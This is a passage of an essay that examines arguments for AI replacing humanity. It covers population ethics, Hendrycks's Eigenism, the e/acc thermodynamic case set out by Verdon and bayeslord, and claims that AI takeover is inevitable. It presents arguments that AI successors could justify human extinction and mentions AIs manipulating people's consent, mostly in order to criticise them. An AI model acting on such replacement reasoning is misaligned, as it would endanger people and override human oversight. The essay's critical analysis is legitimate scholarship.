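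The step from climate damage to replacement is also open to doubt. Someone can think it wrong to leave future people with bad lives when we could easily have left them good ones, without thinking that we must always create the best lives possible. Parents who expect to have a reasonably happy child have no duty to have a happier one instead, or to create a happier artificial mind. Shiller allows that readers may treat the paper as a *reductio*, an argument whose unacceptable conclusion shows that one of its assumptions is false. He suggests that a sceptic could deny that we can create artificial minds or know that we have, claim that something about humans is irreplaceable, or hold that we owe future generations little.

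### A hundred trillion AIs

The successors Shiller has in mind would live better than we do, but another argument for replacement requires only that there be far more of them. Suppose that 8 billion people each have a welfare of 50, on a scale where any life above zero is worth living, and that the same resources could support 100 trillion AIs with a welfare of 1 each. For comparison, the last row shows successors closer to Shiller's.

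| World | Lives | Welfare of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8 billion | 50 | 400 billion | 50 |
| Many barely happy AIs | 100 trillion | 1 | 100 trillion | 1 |
| Fewer, very happy AIs | 8 billion | 90 | 720 billion | 90 |

On the total view, the best world is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing, so the barely happy AIs beat humanity by 250 to 1. On the average view, humanity wins by 50 to 1. On person-affecting views, an outcome can only be worse if it is worse for somebody, so it matters how the replacement happens. A violent replacement is bad because the people killed lose a great deal, while AIs that never exist lose nothing. If everyone lived a full life and freely chose to have no children, nobody would be worse off, so the outcome would be no worse. All these views judge a world by how well the lives in it go, whereas some accelerationists judge it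 by entropy.

The total view's verdict is a version of what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. For any large, happy population, there is some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living but whose total welfare is greater. Many people take this as proof that the total view is wrong, but the conclusion is hard to avoid. Suppose we start with the 8 billion humans, raise each of them from 50 to 51, and add 100 trillion AIs at a welfare of 0.5. This seems to be an improvement, since every human gains and the AIs have lives worth living. Suppose we then bring every human and AI to 1. This seems to be an improvement too, since the total roughly doubles, from about 50 trillion to 100 trillion, the average also doubles, and everyone is equally well off. But the result is almost the world that looked repugnant. Anyone who rejects it has to reject one of the two steps or deny that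 two improvements in a row make the final world better than the first.

The average view avoids this, but it implies that a couple make the world worse by having a happy child who is slightly less happy than average. It also gives no reason to prefer humanity to Shiller's successors, who have higher total and average happiness.

Only the person-affecting view gives us a reason not to replace humanity with either kind of AI, but it has awkward results too. Because of the non-identity problem, its strict form gives us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. It may also protect humanity only until the AIs exist. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that they would then have interests like anyone else's, and that a simple utilitarian would conclude that we should hand them everything and "let humanity perish" if we were no longer useful. The paper reports Nicholas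 Agar's argument that this is a reason not to create such beings.

In *Population axiology*, Greaves (2017) surveys the main theories for ranking outcomes with different populations and finds serious objections to each. She also describes proofs that no theory can satisfy certain sets of conditions that seem compelling, so choosing a theory means deciding which intuition one is least unwilling to give up. The claim that ethics requires replacing humanity because its successors would have more total wellbeing therefore rests on one contested theory.

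### Weighing lives by their connection to us

Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, tries to block replacement without giving up on adding wellbeing together. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on extinction risk, thinks utilitarianism leads to a "temptation of replacement" because it treats everyone's wellbeing as interchangeable. He proposes instead that an agent should value an outcome by the sum

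S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

where w(i) is the wellbeing of each individual and c(i) is that individual's connectedness to the agent. If c is 1 for everyone, the formula gives utilitarianism. If c is 1 for yourself and 0 for everyone else, it gives egoism.

Connectedness measures how much of the agent's "pattern" someone carries, meaning the memories, values, relationships and projects that make the agent who it is. Everyone who carries a piece of the pattern gets an equal share of the credit for it. If only you and your sister remember a childhood holiday, each of you gets half, while a billion speakers of a language get a billionth each. Credit is split among identical copies too, so extra copies add almost nothing. Hendrycks compares deleting 999 of a thousand fresh copies of an AI to closing browser tabs.

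For public decisions, he measures connectedness to the community's pattern rather than one person's. Suppose that a tenth of that pattern is generic material, such as language and common knowledge, and that the rest is in people's particular histories. The shares add up to 1, so 8 billion people at a welfare of 50 give a score of 50. If 100 trillion AIs were added at a welfare of 1, sharing only the generic tenth, nearly all the weight of that tenth would go to them because they vastly outnumber humans. The score would fall to 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1, or 45.1, and another 100 trillion AIs would barely change it. If the AIs replaced humans, the other nine tenths would disappear and the score would be 0.1.

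So Hendrycks can answer the argument from sheer numbers, but his answer to the argument from quality is weaker, because his formula limits connectedness but not wellbeing. In the same example, adding very happy AIs with a welfare of 90 would raise the score to 54. Replacing us with them would still be a loss, but AIs with a welfare above 500 would outweigh all of humanity even if they carried only the generic tenth of our pattern. Such minds may be possible. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests that evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Engineers would not have to copy that imbalance, and might create bliss that no human brain could feel. If the AIs carried half of our pattern, the threshold would fall to 100. Hendrycks wants AIs to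 share our lives and memories, in the hope that they will then protect us as part of themselves, but under his formula that closeness would also make them better replacements for us.

The theory also gives strangers little weight. Hendrycks estimates a typical person's connectedness at 0.577 to themselves, 0.085 to an only child and 0.070 to a close AI companion, if it is sentient. All 7.8 billion foreign strangers together total 0.0049, slightly more than the family dog at 0.0038. One AI companion would therefore count about fourteen times as much as most of the human species. Hendrycks calls the figures illustrative, and argues that we have separate reasons not to harm strangers, because everyone benefits from living where people condemn cruelty. But then killing a stranger is wrong partly because of how it affects the rest of us. The theory also weakens one of the usual reasons for preventing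 extinction, since people a million years from now would carry hardly any of our pattern.

### From a better outcome to a permissible act

Even if a world of AIs would be better than ours, it might be wrong to bring it about. A surgeon who kills one patient and uses the patient's organs to save five others may produce a better outcome, but most people would call that murder. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) describes a similar case, "Suboptimal Earth", in which someone can kill all humans and replace them with new beings, perhaps machines, whose total wellbeing would be slightly greater. Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right.

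Common-sense morality explains why better successors would not justify the end of humanity. According to *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), destroying a person typically wrongs them seriously, unless there are special circumstances such as having no other means of self-defence. The paper applies this to digital persons too, so conscious successors would have the same protection once they existed. But the prospect of creating a happier AI does not justify killing a person today, just as the prospect of having a happier baby would not.

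Knutsson considers several utilitarian replies. One is that replacement isn't so bad. The utilitarian philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö compares it to old people making way for the young, and imagines a night sky in which every light is a "blissful robot", though Knutsson knows of no place where Tännsjö endorses killing anyone. A more practical reply is that killing everyone would almost never be the best option in practice, because the attempt might fail and could fill the universe with suffering. Utilitarians can also say that people do the most good if they firmly resolve never to kill. Knutsson answers that, under utilitarianism, the killing would still be right if the chance came up. With stakes that high, the theory may even imply that a president or the head of a company should calculate whether to kill. Knutsson prefers a form of utilitarianism that aims only to reduce suffering, and that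 view faces a similar objection.

The practical reply gives utilitarians a good reason not to support an AI takeover, since nobody today could be confident of the result. It is much less convincing as an explanation of why killing 8 billion people is wrong, because most of us don't think that greater certainty of success would justify what the surgeon does.

Consent would remove the objection from rights, which is why Shiller rules out force. But everyone would have to consent, and their consent would have to be real, which would be hard to check if AIs were as manipulative as Kulveit fears. A consequentialist can reply that we don't normally demand unanimity. Governments tax people who voted against the tax, and children don't choose the world they are born into. But people who lose a vote on a tax can still campaign to change the law, which people who lost a vote on extinction could not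 do.

Would unanimous consent be enough? In *The memetics of AI successionism*, Kulveit argues that the people alive now have no right to make such a decision for all potential future humans, or to betray the ancestors who struggled and sacrificed to get us here. A consequentialist can reasonably reply to the first point that if people who might never exist have a say, then so do AIs that might never exist, and in the example above those AIs outnumber us by 12,500 to one. The appeal to ancestors isn't much stronger, since many of them would also have objected to votes for women, and their objection wouldn't have made women's suffrage wrong.

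A better objection concerns the people who would make the decision. Hendrycks imagines a mayor of Chicago who sells the city's parks to pay for a supercomputer that feels pleasure thousands of times more intense than ours. He argues that this would betray the people whose interests the mayor holds office to protect, even if it increased total happiness. No city could trust a mayor who reasoned, as a utilitarian might, that public offices exist to produce good outcomes and that the supercomputer is a better one. The same goes for an AI company, which has even less authority to act for humanity.

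The case for replacing humanity could also be wrong. We don't fully understand consciousness or what makes life valuable, and Kulveit warns that replacement could irreversibly destroy things whose worth we haven't yet grasped. If we wait and the case turns out to be sound, our descendants can still act on it.

Moral uncertainty can also favour replacement. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord examine the policy of weighting each theory's valuation by the probability that the theory is true. They show that as the number of lives at stake grows, this policy increasingly favours the total view and a close variant, even for someone who thinks the total view is probably false. Suppose someone gives the total view a 1% chance of being right, and gives the other 99% to a person-affecting view that counts only the 400 billion units of welfare that existing humans would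 lose. Weighted by these probabilities, the total view's gain of 99.6 trillion becomes 996 billion, and the loss of 400 billion becomes 396 billion. In this example, replacement has the higher expected value whenever the total view has more than a 0.4% chance of being right.

This assumes that the two theories measure value on the same scale, which is hard to establish. It also makes everyone's survival depend on a theory you almost certainly reject, and many people would take that as a reason to reject the method. Even a convinced supporter of the total view should not rush. If an AI civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of a thousand years would lose about a millionth of its value. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of an irreversible mistake by more than one in a million, and finding out whether the machines were conscious would surely lower it by much more.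 The main argument against waiting is that some other disaster might destroy humanity first.

There may be no need to choose between humans and AIs. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* proposes giving 99.99% of resources to very happy digital minds and 0.01% to humans. For a total utilitarian, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the AIs everything. For humans, it might be more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. In the example of the barely happy AIs, removing 0.01% of them would reduce total welfare by 10 billion units. If the freed resources let 8 billion humans live at a welfare of 50, the humans would add 400 billion units, so keeping them would be better even on the total view. Getting rid of the humans would raise the total only if the AIs had a welfare of more than 40 each.

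Such a deal would be hard to maintain once humans are the weaker party. The paper suggests creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it. It acknowledges that designing minds to agree to an arrangement may be objectionable, much as engineering a child's genes for obedience would be. But programmers have to give an AI some preferences, and the paper argues that it may be reasonable to choose ones with better consequences.

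## Does physics favour building AI as fast as possible?

Effective accelerationists (e/acc) argue from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, that AI should be built quickly. Their argument doesn't depend on how happy any human or machine would be. Two anonymous accounts, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, posted its founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, in July 2022. In December 2023, Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, whom Fortune (2023) describes as a former quantum computing engineer at Google. Verdon also co-founded Extropic, which designs AI hardware, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

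### The "will of the universe"

Verdon and bayeslord start with the origin of life. They borrow the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, in which matter driven by a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that are good at absorbing that energy and giving it off as heat. From this they infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turns it into entropy, which is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless.

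They argue that life reproduces because more living things burn more free energy, and that intelligence helps them find it faster. They describe companies and states as larger organisms made up of many agents, and capitalism as a form of intelligence, because it moves resources to whoever can use them to keep civilisation growing. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help speed up the process.

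Humans have no special place in this argument. Verdon's line about having "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" comes from this essay, where he also counts himself among the "post-humanists", who think consciousness must move into non-biological bodies to reach the stars. He and bayeslord also dismiss the fear that our successors might feel nothing, writing that there is "no need to worry about creating 'zombie' forms of higher intelligence" because zombies would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" to conscious minds.

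They give almost no support for that claim. They suppose that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain threshold, but thermodynamics doesn't cover experience, so the evidence would have to come from elsewhere. If consciousness used energy without making a machine any better at its work, competition would tend to eliminate it. England is more careful and, according to Nautilus (2016), avoids the word "consciousness" because he finds it too loaded. Anyone who, like Faggella, would accept only conscious successors needs a much better reason than this.

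### What the equations compare

Anyone can tell when a film of a breaking egg is played backwards, even though the laws that govern each atom work equally well in both directions. When the egg hits the floor, its energy spreads into the random motion of countless atoms. For the egg to re-form, all those atoms would have to push back in exactly the right way, which is possible but extremely unlikely.

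The physicist Gavin Crooks worked out how unlikely in a 1999 paper, *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*. For any exact path that a system takes while in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature,

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(Q/kT)

where Q is the heat released into the surroundings, T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature. The quantity kT is about the size of the random jostle that a molecule gets from its neighbours. A path that releases 1 kT is about 2.7 times as likely as the same path in reverse, and one that releases 10 kT is about 22,000 times as likely.

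Nobody can follow the path of every atom in an egg. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, a paper that a journal published the following year, extended the result to changes that an observer can recognise, such as one bacterium becoming two. The general form, as Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, sets it out, amounts to

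Q/kT + ΔS ≥ ln[P(forward) / P(backward)]

Here Q is the average heat released, ΔS is the change in the system's own entropy (in units of k), and ln is the natural logarithm. England calls the result "a precise statement of the Second Law of Thermodynamics", the law that total entropy doesn't fall. According to *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022), some physicists see no need for a new version because the traditional approach can already handle systems that exchange energy with their surroundings.

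Suppose a change is e^20 (about 485 million) times more likely to go forward than back, and the system's own entropy stays the same. The natural logarithm of e^20 is 20, so the change must release at least 20 kT of heat. A cell gets about that much energy from breaking down one molecule of ATP, its chemical fuel. If the system's own entropy rose by 5, the minimum would be 15 kT.

So England's bound sets a minimum price for making something hard to undo. It doesn't follow that a change which releases more heat is likelier to happen in the first place. The bound compares a change with its own reversal, whereas Verdon and bayeslord need to compare different futures that begin from the same present. Suppose a molecule in state A can turn into either B or C, again with no change in its own entropy:

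| Change | Heat released | Chance of happening in an hour | Chance of reversing in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 20 kT | 1 in 2 | about 1 in a billion |
| A to C | 40 kT | 1 in a billion | about 1 in 2 × 10^26 |

Both changes satisfy Crooks's relation exactly. C releases twice as much heat and is far harder to undo, but B is 500 million times more likely to happen. Such a difference usually comes from a barrier that the system must get over first. Petrol would release a great deal of heat by burning, but it can sit in a tank for months because nothing has lit it. Chemists can use thermodynamics to work out which way a reaction can go, but its speed depends on the barriers, which belong to a separate subject called kinetics. This leaves a serious gap in a thermodynamic argument for building AI as fast as possible.

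### What England claimed

England later compared different futures. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2014) derives an equation for the relative odds of two outcomes. An outcome is more likely if more microscopic arrangements correspond to it, if the barriers on the way to it are low, and if the system reliably absorbs and dissipates a lot of energy in reaching it. When the first two factors are equal, the more dissipative outcome tends to be more likely. This result gives the e/acc claim a real basis, so the claim is more than a misunderstanding of the second law.

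But the other factors are rarely equal. The equation measures barriers by how easily the system could go back, since a low mountain pass is easy to cross in both directions. On the equation's logarithmic scale, the extra heat in the example counts 20 in favour of C, but the barriers count about 40 in favour of B. B is therefore favoured by about 20, which is the 500 million to one in the table, and nobody could have predicted this from the heat alone.

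Perunov and colleagues themselves give two reasons to doubt that such an equation is useful. To predict anything, a physicist would need to know the rates of all the possible changes in the system, at which point "we may as well run a fully-detailed microscopic simulation". The averages also depend heavily on events too rare to observe. They avoid part of the problem by considering only the likely paths, and they use simple models to illustrate the general tendency they argue for.

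By 2015, England was presenting dissipative adaptation as a hypothesis that physicists would have to test system by system. One encouraging case was metal beads in oil, which form branching shapes under a high voltage that dissipate energy faster than a random scatter of beads. But he warned that dissipation does not always increase over time. A wine glass that resonates with a singer's note absorbs energy very well until it shatters, and its pieces no longer resonate with the note. Near equilibrium, a system can settle into the state that produces the least entropy.

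The e/acc version omits this caution. In December 2023, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon said the equations show that paths which acquire more free energy and dissipate more heat are "exponentially more likely", but this follows from the equations only if everything else is equal.

Verdon's account of why life reproduces has a similar problem. England calculated that the bacterium *E. coli* releases less than three times the minimum heat that physics requires for it to copy itself, and he admired its efficiency. That efficiency is a little hard to reconcile with the idea that nature rewards burning energy. Verdon could reply that efficient cells leave more descendants, which burn more energy in total. But then the explanation would be natural selection, with the heat as a by-product.

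Kolchinsky accepts the general bound but thinks England misapplied it to living things. The "backward" change in England's calculation is a new cell turning back into exactly the food it came from, which isn't how bacteria die. At their actual death rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation, the bound requires only 7.6 kT of dissipation for each new cell, which is less than the energy from one ATP molecule. The cell actually dissipates more than 40 billion times that much. Kolchinsky concludes that no universal law connects the energy a living thing dissipates with how fast it multiplies and dies. If he is right, we can't use physics to predict which bacterium will take over a flask, let alone which civilisation will take over a galaxy.

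### Planets and black holes

England's theory covers systems that have an outside source of energy and somewhere to put their waste heat. The Earth qualifies, since it receives sunlight and radiates heat into space. But sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on a forest or on bare rock. Mercury, which is much smaller than the Earth but much closer to the Sun, receives roughly the same total amount of sunlight and has no life. The universe has no known outside source of energy, so the theory doesn't apply to it.

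If entropy were the goal, dropping planets into black holes would also be a much better way to produce it than building AI, even if the planets had data centres on them. A black hole with the mass of the Sun has more than a billion billion times as much entropy as the Sun. Black hole entropy grows with the square of the mass, so adding matter increases it enormously.

Verdon doesn't want that, and he can avoid the conclusion because his text also speaks of turning free energy into "utility". In an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold, released in July 2026, he measures progress by the free energy that a civilisation captures and uses to sustain itself and grow. This measure no longer favours black holes, but it also loses most of its support from physics. Thermodynamics has no term for utility and makes no distinction between the heat from a hospital and the heat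 from a forest fire. Turing Church's sympathetic *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) agrees that we should align ourselves with the will of the universe, but doubts the foundations, predicting that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics.

The essay's practical advice owes more to biology than to physics. Verdon and bayeslord cite a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher. By their summary, a population's average fitness improves at a rate proportional to how much fitness varies within it. They want many companies and countries to try many different things, with no central authority to stop them. This works well for restaurants, because bad ones close and good ones get copied without anyone having to know in advance which are good.

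Hsu suggested to Verdon that a more cautious person would want as much variety as possible, so long as the risk of things going very badly for humans is kept as low as possible. Verdon replied that we can't have one without the other, because breakthroughs are extreme events too. That claim is too strong, since engineers test strange aircraft in wind tunnels before putting passengers in them, and aviation has still had its breakthroughs. Fisher's theorem also assumes that some of the population survives. Restaurants can learn from another restaurant's failure, but nobody would be left to learn from an experiment that killed everyone.

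### From "the universe favours" to "we should"

Even if the universe did favour ever greater intelligence, that wouldn't by itself show that we ought to pursue it. Philosophers since David Hume have pointed out that what ought to happen doesn't follow solely from what does happen. A reader's comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* illustrates this with a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body should feed younger organisms. An e/acc supporter can reply that the aim is to expand life, not to accept whatever nature does, and that cancer kills a living person who could have helped. But a tumour also captures energy and copies itself, so the supporter's reasons for preferring the woman, though good, have nothing to do with thermodynamics.

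It is also unclear why an outcome guaranteed by physics would need people to promote it. Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he started the movement partly because pessimism was spreading online, and that believing in a bad future makes it more likely. If online pessimism can change which future we get, then physics does not settle the outcome, and we can ask which future we want.

Verdon's best reply is that our values already track persistence, but imprecisely. He told Hsu that pain signals that we are in danger of dying or of failing to pass on our genes or ideas, and that pleasure and pain together are a "biased and noisy estimator" of our chances of lasting. He would rather aim directly at persistence, which he thinks physics can measure. On this view he is correcting the values we already have, as a thermometer corrects someone who judges a fever by touch, rather than jumping from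 facts to values. He adds that people who try to maximise pleasure can end up with slot machines, drugs and virtual reality, which is a fair criticism of the view that only pleasure matters.

What we care about can differ from the purpose for which a feeling evolved. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but a couple who use contraception aren't mistaken about what they want. Verdon says that a break-up hurts because it lowers our chances of passing on our genes or ideas. But an eighty-year-old widower who never wanted children still grieves for his wife, and it would be strange to call his grief a faulty estimate of those chances.

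Verdon himself judges futures by more than persistence. He told Hsu that suffering is "not even an objective thing" in physics. Yet in the same conversation he objected to a world government with a monopoly on AI because it would cause suffering and oppression, called life under it "no way to live", and said he would rather die than let it happen. By his stated measure, a tyranny would be better than a free society if it lasted longer and captured more energy. He expects that a tyranny would stagnate, and it might. But his disgust doesn't seem to depend on that forecast, and most readers will share it whether or not the forecast is right.

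Verdon also argues that people must "accelerate or die": those who hold back will lose out to those who don't, so anyone who wants to be part of the future should join in. This argument avoids Hume's objection because it needs only the wish to survive and a claim about competition, which is a matter for economics and politics more than for physics. But it depends on who or what is supposed to survive. Hsu asked about people who say that nothing could compensate them for the disappearance of humans. Verdon answered that evolution made us want our own genes and ideas to last, and that we should step back and look at the whole, since we all consist of the same rare and precious "lifelike matter". That answer doesn't address the concern of a woman who wants her grandchildren to live. If faster AI development endangers them, her wish for their survival is a reason to slow it down.

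Verdon compares people who put humans at the centre of ethics with those who put the Earth at the centre of the solar system. Astronomers could show by observation that the planets go round the Sun, but observation can't show that someone is wrong to care more about their grandchildren than about lifelike matter in general.

### Has Verdon changed his mind?

Verdon's emphasis has changed. He once wrote, in a post quoted in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), that his side was building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". By the end of 2024 he was discussing decentralised AI and whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI". In the 2026 interview on Manifold, he called for a "symbiotic outcome" in which neither humans nor machines live as parasites on the other, and hoped that AI would help people to improve their own genes and live longer. He wants open-source AI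 to spread power widely, because concentrated power attracts people who want to abuse it, and whoever corrupts the centre controls everything. This is a serious argument, but it does not depend on thermodynamics.

The founding text recommended working directly on moving intelligence out of biological bodies. Verdon now describes that as one of several paths, alongside genetic engineering and merging with machines, and also expects some machines to become "completely unanchored from humans". He still does not rule out a future without humans. He told Hsu that humans who stay as they are will gradually "die out", and that he is "at peace with all these paths", partly because he thinks nobody can stop them.

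## Is an AI takeover inevitable?

Many people who don't accept Verdon's argument from physics still agree with him that nobody can prevent a future without humans. Technological determinism is the view that human choices barely alter the course of technology. If it is true, there is little point in asking whether our successors would be conscious or happy, because we could do little to change the outcome.

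The claim that AI will inevitably replace humanity combines three predictions: someone will build AI that far exceeds human abilities, humans will then lose control of the world to it, and humans will then die out. Two well-known recent arguments for inevitability cover only some of these predictions. The founders of the company Mechanize defend something close to the first, and Richard Sutton defends the first two.

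### A stream or a ship's captain

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy, argue that physics and economic incentives have already fixed roughly which technologies we will develop, and in what order. They compare humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley", rather than a ship's captain who chooses a destination and steers around storms. People can put barriers in the stream's way, they say, but it will eventually reach the valley floor.

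Their main evidence is that several people often invent the same thing at once. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the patent office. Isolated societies also arrive at similar solutions. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farms, street grids, money and officials who collected taxes. AI seems to fit the pattern, since OpenAI trained GPT-4 about two years after enough computing power became available.

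They then argue that economic pressure will lead to full automation. A vacuum cleaner makes a human cleaner faster, but someone still has to be in the room. A company with a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms at once without sending anyone. The founders think the same reasoning applies to nearly every job, so companies and countries that insist on keeping human workers will fall behind. They welcome full automation, and end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

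The essay never mentions extinction. It predicts an economy that doesn't need human workers, but humans in that economy could still keep the vote, control of the armies and the power to shut the machines down. *Human agency at stake*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that automation is inevitable but argues that people can still decide who owns the machines and who benefits from them.

The telephone would clearly have arrived without Bell. By the same reasoning, if one AI company shut down tomorrow, its rivals would probably build much the same systems a little later. But nobody was trying to stop the telephone. Simultaneous invention is much better evidence of what happens when many people want a technology and no one stands in the way than of what would happen if governments that could stop it decided to do so.

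Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, compares the founders' view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. Drago also runs an AI company, which aims to help workers rather than replace them, so both sides have a commercial interest. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, and that the Incas loaded goods onto llamas although llamas can pull carts. His best example is renewable energy. Governments and investors supported solar and wind power for years before they could compete with fossil fuels, as they now do. Drago calls this "differential technological development", speeding up a safer technology so that it arrives in time to replace or counter a dangerous one.

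The wheel is a weak example for him, because the founders can reply that societies without the best technology, such as the Aztecs, tend to lose to societies that have it. Solar power is a better example, and it casts doubt on the claim that the order of inventions is fixed. But it shows people adding a technology they wanted, and the world still burns a lot of coal and oil.

The founders' narrower claim is that people can't forgo a technology that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Drago objects that nobody could prove this wrong, because whenever people give up a technology, the founders can say its advantages weren't overwhelming. That is a danger if we judge the advantages afterwards, but we can avoid it by asking what people at the time thought they were giving up.

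In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) study "transformationalists", people who expect AI to change society profoundly. Strong transformationalists think this change is certain, while weak ones, such as Nick Bostrom, think it is likely as long as progress continues and superintelligence is possible. Confident forecasts of this kind are at least a century old. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had started from the growth of coal output, predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

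Fisher and Severini argue that people who are certain about AI must also be certain about three things that computer science alone can't settle: whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far ahead anyone can forecast technology, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall. Sceptics who extrapolate from growth curves have done no better than enthusiasts. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis expected internet use to level off at about 72%, but it has since passed 90% in the United States.

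Their paper appeared in January 2025, and AI has improved so quickly since then that the first link now looks more probable. Still, the evidence mostly concerns what will happen if people keep trying to build superhuman AI. Whether they will keep trying is a separate question, to which some past cases are relevant.

### When people held a technology back

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected dozens of such cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Maas thinks we underestimate how often this happens because hardly anyone remembers the weapons that were never built. Some of his examples are doubtful. He says electric cars declined in the early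 twentieth century partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but poor batteries may have mattered more.

Human cloning is the case people mention most often, and Barnett and his co-founders admit that it looks like a counterexample. They reply that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. They are right that this makes cloning a weak test. A cloned baby takes as long to grow up as any other baby, and many people find the idea repugnant, so giving it up was a small sacrifice. An AI company, by contrast, can start earning money from a new model within days.

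Nuclear power was more expensive to give up. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, safety rules made nuclear plants in the United States about ten times as expensive to build, and Italy banned nuclear power. Some countries' restrictions have led to tens of billions of dollars in losses and thousands of deaths a year, because they burned coal instead and coal smoke kills people. Accidents frightened the public, and regulators knew that people would blame them for a disaster but give them little credit for cheap electricity. Because companies built fewer plants, they also learned less about building them cheaply.

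The Mechanize founders reply that countries could easily manage without nuclear power because they had coal, gas and dams. That is partly true, and AI has no equally good substitute. But nuclear plants are also easy to see being built, whereas a data centre training a dangerous AI may look just like one updating a search engine. The danger from nuclear power also grows roughly in proportion to the number of plants, while a single superintelligence might be enough to endanger everyone. Rules that worked as well as nuclear safety rules might therefore not work well enough for AI.

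Geoengineering is harder for the founders to explain. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, and AI Impacts estimates that this could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. Yet climate scientists and activists have prevented even small experiments. The obvious explanation is that nobody can charge people for a cooler planet. AI Impacts says the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting a strong temptation is uncertainty about who would collect the gains. Companies already charge for AI, so that uncertainty doesn't apply to it.

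Biological weapons are in some ways the closest comparison to AI. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and an international treaty banned such weapons a few years later. Countries gave them up partly because they were dangerous to their owners. Generals had never much liked them, because germs act slowly, drift with the wind and can infect the army that releases them. But the treaty had no inspectors, so at least one signatory, the Soviet Union, was able to run a huge secret programme.

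An AI that nobody could control would also be dangerous to its owner. The founders argue that countries can't forgo a technology that gives them an overwhelming advantage, but an AI that killed its builders would give them no advantage. Competition pushes companies towards AI that they believe they can control. They may be wrong, and the temptation to keep going is strong because each improvement is profitable and nobody knows where the danger begins. But a takeover would then result from a hurried mistake, which people can sometimes avoid.

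The founders prefer to test their claim on nuclear weapons. They have a point, since several countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. But stockpiles are far smaller than at the height of the Cold War, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This history suggests that people will build an overwhelmingly useful weapon but can still limit how many countries have it and how they use it. For AI, limits imposed after it is built might come too late. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than stopping its spread once the designs and skills exist.

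Restraint would still be difficult. Maas warns that past restraint often depended on conditions that are weak or missing for AI, such as a long development period with no profit until the end, a single institution in charge, or a public that disliked the technology. A ban would also have to cover more than computer chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train an AI to a given level by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 243 data centres to train today would take only one in five years. The paper therefore proposes restricting research as well as hardware, and predicts that the halt would last for decades.

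### Sutton's four steps

Sutton presented his argument in the interview with Patel in which he also said that we should be proud of succession. It has four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and people don't agree about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
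4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will inevitably gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans" is "sort of inevitable". Patel accepted all four steps and the conclusion, so neither of them tested the argument in the interview.

The first step is true, but stopping one technology requires much less than agreement about how to run the world. In 1987, countries that disagreed about almost everything else agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI would be harder to stop, because it is worth far more money and because countries such as the United States and China see each other as rivals. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused. One lesson researchers have drawn from this, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI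 Governance Research* (2025), is that rivals won't consider a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. That lesson can help people draft a better treaty, so the Baruch Plan's failure doesn't show that all such plans are hopeless.

Sutton's argument may not need its second step. Engineers have built language models that do remarkable things without understanding in detail how the models work, and they might build a superintelligence the same way. That would make his conclusion more likely, but it would also undermine one of his reasons for welcoming it, since he told Patel that we will understand the minds we design.

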